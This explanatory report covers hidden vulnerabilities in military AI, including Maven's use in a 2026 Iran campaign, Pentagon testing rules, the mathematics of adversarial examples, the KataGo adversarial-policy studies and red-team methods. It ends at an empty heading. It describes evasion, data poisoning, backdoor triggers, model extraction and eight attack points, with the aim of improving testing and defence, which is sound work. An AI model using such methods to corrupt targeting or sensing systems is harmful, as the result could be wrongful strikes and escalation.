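# Hidden cyber-vulnerabilities in military AI: weak verification, adversarial attack and the risk of escalation

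## Defence AI, how it is tested, and what an attack on it means

Defence AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes software that picks out vehicles in drone video, steers a robot across rough ground, sorts intelligence reports or watches a computer network for intruders. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Armed forces test these systems before fielding them, but mostly with inputs they expect, while an enemy will look for inputs they don't. A weakness that the tests missed can produce a wrong target or a false warning. Commanders act on these outputs, and other governments respond to what commanders do, so the damage may spread beyond the system.

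### How a model gets its behaviour

A conventional program is a list of instructions. If an alarm should sound whenever an aircraft comes within 50 kilometres, a programmer writes a line that compares the distance with 50, and anyone who reads code can check that line. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes rule-based AI of this sort as "just software", which standard methods can test.

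A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters. Some image-recognition models have hundreds of millions of them, and language models have billions. To build a model that recognises tanks, developers collect thousands of pictures and have people label them. The training procedure runs each picture through the model, measures how far the answer is from the label, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, the model is f(x; θ), where x is the picture and θ is the set of parameters, and training adjusts θ to make the average error over the examples as small as possible.

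Training produces a kind of rule, but the rule is spread across all the parameters, and no single parameter represents "has a turret". The average also covers only the examples that the developers collected, so it doesn't directly constrain what f does with a picture unlike any of them. Training also involves chance, so training twice on the same data can give two different models. Testers have to allow for this under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI.

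In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data, which is useful for spotting anything unusual. In reinforcement learning, it makes a series of choices and adjusts based on the results. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then summarise, answer questions or write code.

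### Military uses in 2026

Target recognition relies on vision models that mark objects of interest in video, satellite or infrared images. The marks can appear on an analyst's screen or guide a gun turret or a drone that aims itself. Autonomous vehicles use similar models to interpret their surroundings. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a ground vehicle that navigates with cameras, lidar, radar and GPS, and a small drone whose AI lets it finish a mission after jamming has cut off its human pilot. Bastian manages the SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme uses a red team (testers who attack a system as an opponent would) to test vehicles like these.

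In cyber defence, a model learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it. The Department of Defense guidebook lists this kind of anomaly detection as a common use of unsupervised learning.

Decision support has attracted more attention this year than any other use of defence AI. Decision-support software gathers information, ranks options and presents them to a person. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

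### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

Maven grew out of a project the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models find possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each. A user picks one, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. Language models let users question the data in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

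The United States used Maven at scale in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). The White House's breakdown, reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The total averages about 340 a day, apparently well below the software's capacity. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, puts that capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, 2026).

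The size of this change depends on the baseline. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at a little more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staffing figures may show the change better than either comparison. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000.

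Maven has kept growing and changing during the war, which was still going on in late November. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When the war began, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official saying that Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon office that runs Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and outside experts have asked it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered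 rebrand*).

Public figures on accuracy are scarce and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. A strike on the first day of the war shows the limits of that assurance. A US cruise missile hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Death counts range from 156, including 120 children, in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, to at least 175 in the Breaking Defense report. The building had once belonged to a military base, and intelligence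 records still listed it as part of one. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare old images with new ones had little reason to doubt the record, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear. Later press reports, summarised by O'Connor, also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

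A bad record led to a missile strike despite human review. Nobody in these accounts suggests that an enemy tampered with anything, but an opponent who managed to alter such a record might be able to cause a strike in the same way.

### Verification, validation and two rounds of testing

Engineers both verify and validate a system. Verification means checking that it meets its specification. If the contract requires the model to find nine in ten vehicles at two kilometres in daylight, testers measure how many it finds under those conditions. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the real setting, which may show that the specification itself is wrong. For example, a model can pass the daylight test and be of no use to a crew that mostly moves at night.

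The Pentagon also divides testing by stage. Developmental testing happens while the builders are still changing the system and can fix any problems found. In operational testing, real users work with the finished system in realistic conditions. For cybersecurity, *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users and a representative environment, which can include the help desk and the people who defend the network. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the weapons programmes, judges whether the weapons work.

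Tests of machine-learning models depend heavily on which data the testers use. The Department of Defense manual on operational tests distinguishes four sets. Developers fit the model to training data, then tune its settings on validation data from the same population. This tuning has little to do with validation in the sense above. They measure the finished model on test data, which developers and testers share. The testers keep the fourth set, the independent test data, to themselves. It shares no examples with the other sets and includes situations unlike those in the training data, so it can reveal when a model works well only on data like its developers' own.

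This guidance covers attacks somewhat loosely. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods for the developmental stage. The operational manual gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what testers measure, but lists evaluation under attack among the things that tests of a model "may include". The manual also leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods mature, so its procedures do not cover the language models in Maven.

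### Flaws in code and weaknesses in what a model has learned

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in a program's instructions. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, an attacker sends one that is too long, and the program runs the attacker's code. Because the mistake is in a specific part of the code, once somebody finds it, a programmer can correct it, rerun the old tests and send out a patch.

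Even if the code that runs a model is faultless, the model can give a badly wrong answer to some inputs because of the parameters it learned in training. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a committee of the US National Academies, uses the best-known example. Researchers made small alterations to stop signs, which led a vision model to classify them as speed-limit signs, without having to break into a computer. Such weaknesses are also harder to repair than faulty code, because repair usually means retraining the model, which shifts parameters throughout it and can introduce new errors. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) adds that greater resilience often means worse performance, and that fixing one weakness may make another worse.

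AI systems can produce wrong results without being attacked. The committee's definition of "AI corruption" includes both deliberate manipulation and accidental causes, such as fog on a sensor or a hardware fault. Models also lose accuracy as conditions become less like their training data, for instance when landscapes change or lenses get dirty. Someone who sees only the wrong result may be unable to tell whether an attack caused it.

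A military AI system can still be attacked through its networks, passwords, suppliers and insiders. An intruder who reaches the server this way has less need for an image crafted to fool the model. The National Academies committee thought that these older kinds of attack might be an even larger risk than the new ones specific to AI.

### Kinds of attack

Security specialists sort attacks by the property they damage: integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means the data, the model and its outputs are what they should be. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

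Most of the attacks peculiar to machine learning go after integrity:

- Evasion alters what a finished model receives and leaves the model alone. The altered input is an adversarial example, and people often cannot see the change. Saltini gives the case of drone imagery that someone has modified to hide a mobile missile launcher.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it learns something false. A poisoned model might miss real targets or take friendly forces for hostile ones.
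- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning. The model works normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular marking on a vehicle. In the form that worries the National Academies committee most, the attacker leaves every training label correct, so a check of the labels finds nothing wrong.

Model extraction damages confidentiality. The attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out how it behaves or to build a copy. In model inversion, a related attack, the attacker reconstructs parts of the training data, which may be classified in a military model. Either attack can help with later evasion, since an opponent with a good copy can take time to search it for mistakes.

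Denial of service damages availability by flooding or disabling a system until its users can no longer rely on it. It is an old technique and works on any computer system. A logistics model that goes down at the wrong moment can still leave units short of supplies.

### The life of a system, and eight places to attack it

In a defence AI system, sensors first send pictures or signals to a data store, where staff clean and label the data. Developers train a model on the data, evaluate it and package it, and may add it to a shared catalogue that other programmes can use. The model then goes to equipment in the field, where it runs on live data, a step called inference. Bastian drew this path on a SABER slide in March 2025 and marked eight points where an attacker could strike. In the list below, the example model recognises missile launchers in drone pictures.

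1. The surroundings, before training. The opponent changes the scene that the drones record, for example with decoys, so that the training data are wrong from the start.
2. The sensor. The opponent interferes with the camera or another instrument directly.
3. The link from the sensor to the data store. The pictures leave the camera intact and arrive corrupted.
4. The database. An intruder changes stored pictures or their labels, which is poisoning in its most direct form.
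5. The model. Someone with access to the development pipeline tampers with the model itself, and the data can be perfectly clean.
6. The live feed. The opponent degrades the data that reach the model in the field, so that it has little to work with.
7. The model's answers. The opponent probes the working model to extract information about it or to recreate its training data.
8. The scene in front of the fielded model. The opponent displays the trigger for a backdoor, or an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that works as an adversarial example on a physical object.

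Attackers need much more access at some points than at others. Tampering with the database or the model takes a break-in, a dishonest insider or a compromised supplier, and good conventional security makes all of these harder. The National Academies committee called cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks on AI. It helps much less against an opponent who rearranges the scene or fixes a patch to a truck, because that opponent never touches the network. Some attacks also require access at two points. A backdoor trigger at point 8 works only if somebody has already planted the backdoor, most likely at point 4 or 5 and perhaps years earlier, when a different office was responsible for security.

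It is uncertain how easily an opponent could do any of this in war. Saltini argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one, which would put such attacks within reach of poorer states and armed groups. Bastian was more cautious about the evidence, saying in a presentation that most academic work had ignored attacks that someone could physically carry out against a whole system, and that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. He also argued that armed forces were using these systems without knowing the risks, since no one was testing for them.

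### From a missed weakness to another state's reaction

Suppose an intruder poisoned the launcher model's training pictures two years before a crisis. The testers took their test pictures from the same store, the model scored well, and they missed the weakness. As tension rises, the opponent displays the trigger, and the model stops detecting the opponent's launchers. A different backdoor might make the model identify empty trucks as launchers.

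The officers who use the system see a map that looks much as it did the day before, and they may have little time to question it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed about Iran, called the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small". So the officers act on the map and move forces or strike. The opposing government sees a deliberate act and responds, because it cannot know that the officers were relying on a corrupted picture. If that government planted the backdoor, it may still have misjudged how the other side would act on the false picture.

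This sequence can stop at any step. A tester may find the backdoor, an analyst may check the screen against another source, or the second government may wait and ask before it responds. Saltini is most concerned about surveillance systems that feed nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Corrupted data from these systems could wrongly persuade a government that an attack was imminent.

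## Why a system can pass its tests and still be open to attack

Even a model that nobody has poisoned can pass its tests and then fail under attack. Ordinary tests estimate how often a system fails on the inputs it usually receives, while an attacker cares whether any input makes it fail and how hard that input is to find. A system that very rarely fails in ordinary use can therefore still fail almost every time an attacker wants it to.

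### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers show a launcher-recognition model 3,000 pictures, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in service, and it gets every one right. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the model fails on a share p of such pictures, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before a clean run becomes implausible, and set the limit at a chance of 5%:

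(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of pictures. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but 3,000 frames from a single drone flight amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. It also assumes that the pictures in service come from the same population as the pictures in the test. A change of season can break that assumption, and an attacker breaks it deliberately by choosing the picture the system sees.

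If a model fails on one picture in a million, a test with 3,000 random pictures will find no failures 99.7% of the time. The testers would then be correct to report a failure rate below 0.1%. But an opponent who finds one of the pictures that cause a failure, and can get the camera to capture it, can make the model fail every time.

Researchers distinguish average-case from worst-case performance. The average-case failure rate is the probability that the model's answer f(x) is wrong when x comes from the usual population. For the worst case, the researcher specifies which changes δ an attacker may make to x, and counts x as a failure if any permitted δ makes f(x + δ) wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted δ. A random test tries perhaps one δ for each input, while an attacker can search through all the permitted ones.

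### How small changes add up

The bad inputs can lie very close to ordinary ones and still almost never turn up by chance. A calculation based on *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, the inputs are the brightness values, from 0 to 1, of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 picture. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The model reports a launcher when the score is above zero, and this picture scores 0.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image and hard to see.

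To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With 10,000 pixels, the score falls by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer reports a launcher.

Now a tester adds random noise of the same size, tossing a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical effect is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. Noise would change the model's answer for this picture only if it had 50 times its typical effect, which in practice never happens. The tester could test the model on noisy pictures for years and correctly report that it copes with random changes of 0.01 per pixel.

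In general, if m is the average size of the weights, a chosen change of ε per input moves the score by εmn. When the weights are all the same size, random changes of ε move it by about εm√n. The chosen change therefore moves the score about √n times as far, which is 100 times for this picture and 1,000 times for a picture with a million pixels. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the length of the shortest change that takes a linear model to the point of switching its answer as |w·x| / ‖w‖, the score divided by the length of the list of weights. Here that is 0.5. If the picture's pixels are all around 0.5, its length is about 50, so a change of 1% of that length is enough.

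Goodfellow and colleagues also tried this on real data, with a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of the ordinary digits wrong, and 99% wrong after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction. The shift is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

### How far this carries over to deep networks

The vision models in defence AI are deep networks, which pass an input through many layers and are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are still linear enough to share linear models' vulnerability to small changes in the input, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. When the researchers used this idea to make small changes to images of digits, one deep network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%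 in its wrong answers.

The same researchers trained networks on digits with random noise as large as the attack, and these networks still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits. Training on attacked digits lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Some attacked digits also caused errors in networks other than the one used to make them, so an opponent may not need a copy of the exact model.

The linear explanation has held up less well than these results. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes it as the generally accepted explanation at the time and proposes a rival. The linear explanation assumes that a network behaves linearly over the short distance between a picture and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that assumption false, because the network's response bends over that distance, and more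 so in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, reports no consensus on the cause.

The figures of 1.0 and 0.01 therefore shouldn't be used to predict how far a deep network's output will move. But researchers have directly measured a gap between the effects of random and chosen changes in deep networks too. One reason for hope is that a deep network, unlike the linear model, can in principle give a constant answer in the area around each training example and still give different answers to different examples. Standard training, however, includes nothing that would make it do so.

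### Between the test points

The Pentagon makes a similar criticism of its own methods in its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. The guidebook discusses design of experiments, a standard way to get the most information out of a limited number of trials. Testers choose the factors that matter, such as distance and light, run the system at planned combinations of them, and fit a curve or surface to the results. They then use the fit to predict how the system would perform at untested combinations. If a model finds 96% of vehicles at one kilometre and 90% at two, for example, they would expect about 93% at one and a half.

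Testing a system at selected points and inferring its performance between them works well for most physical systems. An aircraft's performance changes smoothly across most of its range, and engineers know from physics where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. Testers also know from research on human users that conversation over a voice link gets abruptly worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur. They may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of lying at its edges, and the results at the test points put no limit on the errors between them. The Department of Defense concludes that designed experiments "tend to overestimate the predictability" of machine-learning systems and fail to find their worst behaviour. It expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance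 separately, and to use red teams for the worst case.

A test plan that varies distance and light has two factors, while the picture in the linear example has 10,000 pixels. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by one fixed step, there would be 2^10,000 versions of that single picture, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The guidebook suggests spacing test points more densely than usual, which should help to find common failures, but no practical number of points could cover that many versions.

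Averages can also hide failures that the testers did observe. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. Models that estimate quantities, such as the distance to a target, can combine a small average error with a few enormous ones. Developers can train such a model to limit its largest errors, but this usually raises the average error, so they have little reason to do it if the contract specifies only average performance.

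### What independent test data can add

The independent test set mainly guards against a system scoring well only on its developers' own data. Under the Department of Defense manual on operational tests, testers build this set around existing planning scenarios, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and enlarge it over time. These steps make the 3/n calculation more trustworthy. A larger set also lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, to 0.01% after 30,000 trials without a failure.

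The unfamiliar conditions in the test set are valuable because, as the National Academies committee warned, models cannot reliably recognise when data are unlike anything in their training. But testers include a snow scene because the army may have to fight in snow, whether or not this particular model gets such scenes wrong. An attacker starts from the model and looks for anything it gets wrong, including pictures that no planning scenario would produce.

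The committee thought tests on held-out data would catch an attack that pushed overall performance below the required level. These tests would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Even a very strong model can have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had faced a strong opponent in every training game. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

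The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random parameters and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed that network any position and see the output, but they gave the adversary no access to the network's parameters. They raised the difficulty in stages, first by using later versions of KataGo and then by letting KataGo search more positions before each move.

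Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won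 72% of 50 games. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The strategy worked even when the bot had a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to win. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

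### Three defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. They also trained a copy of KataGo against an attacker for nine rounds, with the two taking turns to train. To check whether the usual network design was to blame, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each program. The 27% comes from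 *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
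| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo copy after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rates don't form a trend, since some attackers trained for much longer than others. Nearly all the reliable attacks were still versions of the ring. To human players, these versions differed only slightly and were no harder to defend against, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one version to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to pointlessly give away two stones. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

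The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had practised against. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. It was easier to stop a known attack than the next new one, so a tester who reruns an old attack after a repair learns only whether that attack still works.

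The win rates don't transfer to a target-recognition model. The researchers had a copy of the program and could play it as often as they liked, and an enemy may not have that kind of access to a classified system. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But a Go player can attack only with legal moves, while an enemy in the field has many more options. The experiments at least undermine the argument that a system must be secure because it performs superbly in ordinary use.

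### What has happened since

Researchers have had the same difficulty defending other learned agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that work through other agents in a shared environment. Retraining the victims against these attackers did not protect them well. A more elaborate defence worked with one attacker and one victim when the attack was known in advance, but failed when the attackers retrained under changed conditions. Searching for weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that can search for situations in which an agent plays badly without having to train an adversary.

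Recent news from Go is harder to interpret. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately senseless moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This fits the earlier experiments, but it is a player's remark, not a new trial. A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). That match is weak evidence about hidden weaknesses because Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by protecting his lead with careful, conventional play, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

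### Signs that nobody looked for the worst case

An official who has to rely on a test report can often tell from the report itself that the testers measured only the average. Some signs to look for:

- All the performance figures are averages, and the report doesn't give the worst result or the conditions that produced it.
- The robustness tests used random noise, blur or bad weather. Nobody chose changes to make this particular model fail.
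- The testers fixed every input in advance, so no trial built on what an earlier one had revealed.
- The report predicts performance between test points from a fitted curve, and nobody searched for failures there.
- The testers removed extreme errors as outliers without finding out what caused them.
- The report calls the system robust but doesn't state which changes an attacker could make, or how much time, computing power and access the testers had when they looked for failures.
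- After a repair, the testers reran the attack that had prompted it and did not try to find a new one.

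## Testing by attack: red teams and what they find

A red team looks for the inputs and conditions that make a particular system fail. Engineers learn from its results what to repair and how much effort an attacker needs to cause a failure. A launcher-recognition model that two people can defeat in an afternoon is far riskier to rely on than one that ten specialists need three months to defeat, though a report might list both as vulnerable.

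### From threat model to retest

Testers begin with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. For a drone that searches for missile launchers, it might describe a hostile army that wants to hide its launchers, knows roughly which drone it faces, and can paint or cover its own vehicles but can't get into the drone's network. An army that can get into the network requires a very different test. The National Academies committee wanted the US Air Force to study both an opponent who never gets past the cyber defences and relies on camouflage and concealment, and one who breaks in and then attacks the model.

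Testers next decide how much access the red team gets. With white-box access, the team has the model's parameters. With grey-box access, it has some inside knowledge, such as the model's design or part of the training data. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read the outputs, and hidden-box testers can't query the model at all. Bastian's SABER programme plans to try all four levels, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). More access usually lets a team find more weaknesses in the time it has, but testing with less access gives a better idea of what a real enemy could do.

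The team then searches for failures one test at a time, using each result to choose the next test. Suppose the model recognises a launcher from directly overhead but stops recognising it beyond some viewing angle, and the testers want to find that angle to within one degree across a 64-degree range. With a plan fixed in advance, they would fly 64 passes. If they start in the middle and halve the remaining range after each pass, they need six, because 2^6 = 64. This works only if the model's answer switches once across the range, which is often untrue of learned models, so real searches are more elaborate. The adversary that beat KataGo used the same principle, since each game shaped the next.

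An attack that works on a desktop computer may fail outdoors. Bastian points out in his call for proposals that a printed patch has to work despite changes in viewing angle, light, weather and glare. The red team therefore repeats its attacks on the whole system in the field, with all its sensors running and real operators watching the screen. The operators might notice something odd, or a thermal camera might detect a truck that the ordinary camera missed. Field tests can also reveal more serious failures than desktop tests did, for instance when minor weaknesses in two components combine.

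Engineers then fix what they can, and the team repeats the original attack, checks that ordinary performance hasn't dropped, and searches again for other failures.

### Six phases of Pentagon cyber testing

The Pentagon already has a procedure much like this for conventional cybersecurity. Its 2020 guidebook divides the work into six phases, the first four in developmental testing and the last two in operational testing. On a March 2025 slide, Bastian compared these phases with what existed for AI.

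| Phase of cyber testing | What testers do | AI counterpart in March 2025, according to Bastian |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the requirements | Establish what the system must withstand | Concepts only |
| Characterise the attack surface | List the points where an attacker could get in or have an effect | Concepts only |
| Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for weaknesses with the developers' help | Isolated efforts |
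| Adversarial developmental testing | Attack the system while its builders can still change it | None |
| Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the finished system with its owners' help | None |
| Adversarial assessment | Attack the finished system while real users and defenders operate it | None |

Eleven months later the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued a manual on the developmental part of this work, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). It applies to all of the department's systems, including early prototypes, and requires testing before every decision to authorise a system's use on military networks. Testers must be independent of the developers. They plan for an enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, and must state in the plan how freely they may change tactics during the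 test. They also check that repairs haven't created new vulnerabilities, and finish this before the final review that clears a system for operational testing.

These rules would suit an AI red team well, but the manual gives little specific advice on AI. In a table of places to look for weaknesses, the AI entry tells planners to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. It doesn't name evasion, the attack that needs the least access, and gives no procedure for testing any of these attacks. Elsewhere the manual tells programmes to bring AI specialists into the planning group "as appropriate".

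The manual's section on threat hunting comes closer to a method, suggesting automated fuzzing (feeding a system huge numbers of odd inputs) to set off hidden triggers. That might expose a crude backdoor in a model, but the National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger. More detailed guidance may exist. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information centre, list a separate online appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems, planned for August 2025.

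### How much access would an enemy have?

Much of the academic research on attacking AI assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model and complete control over its input. The National Academies committee concluded that attacks needing such "unimpeded access" were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, because of those systems' existing protections. On this view, a white-box red team, which has this access, can spend months on attacks that an enemy is unlikely to be able to carry out.

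The same committee supplied much of the counterargument. Attacks can transfer between models, as some did in the digit experiments, so an opponent can develop an attack on a public model and then try it on the military one. Model inversion can work with only limited access to the model, and an opponent who rearranges the scene needs no access at all. A leaked copy of the training or test data would help an attacker find inputs that cause failures, even if nobody had altered the data. The committee's conclusion therefore covers one class of attack and gives little reassurance about the others.

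A model is also harder to keep secret on a drone than on a server in the United States, because the server can sit behind several layers of defence, while the drone flies over enemy territory and may come down there. SABER's rules allow its red team to extract a model's parameters from the equipment that carries it, which suggests that DARPA takes this possibility seriously.

Bastian treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks might do in the field, and how close real attacks come to that bound is an open question. An attack's chance of success in the field can be roughly estimated by multiplying three probabilities: that the attacker gets the necessary access, that the attack then works in the laboratory, and that it still works in the field. As an invented example, suppose an attack works 95% of the time in the laboratory but requires a stolen copy of the model. If the attacker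 has a 10% chance of stealing one, and half of laboratory successes carry over to the field, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5). A cruder attack that needs no access and works 40% of the time in the laboratory succeeds 20% of the time (1 × 0.4 × 0.5). The attack with the highest published success rate may therefore not be the one to worry about most.

Testers can give one team full access to the system, to find as many weaknesses as possible, and make another team break in, to see how many of those weaknesses an enemy could reach. When there is no time for a real break-in, testers can use a "white card", an instruction to carry on as if the team had already stolen the password. The Department of War manual asks that reports disclose any use of white cards, so that readers can tell a demonstrated break-in from an assumed one.

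### How well the ordinary protections have held

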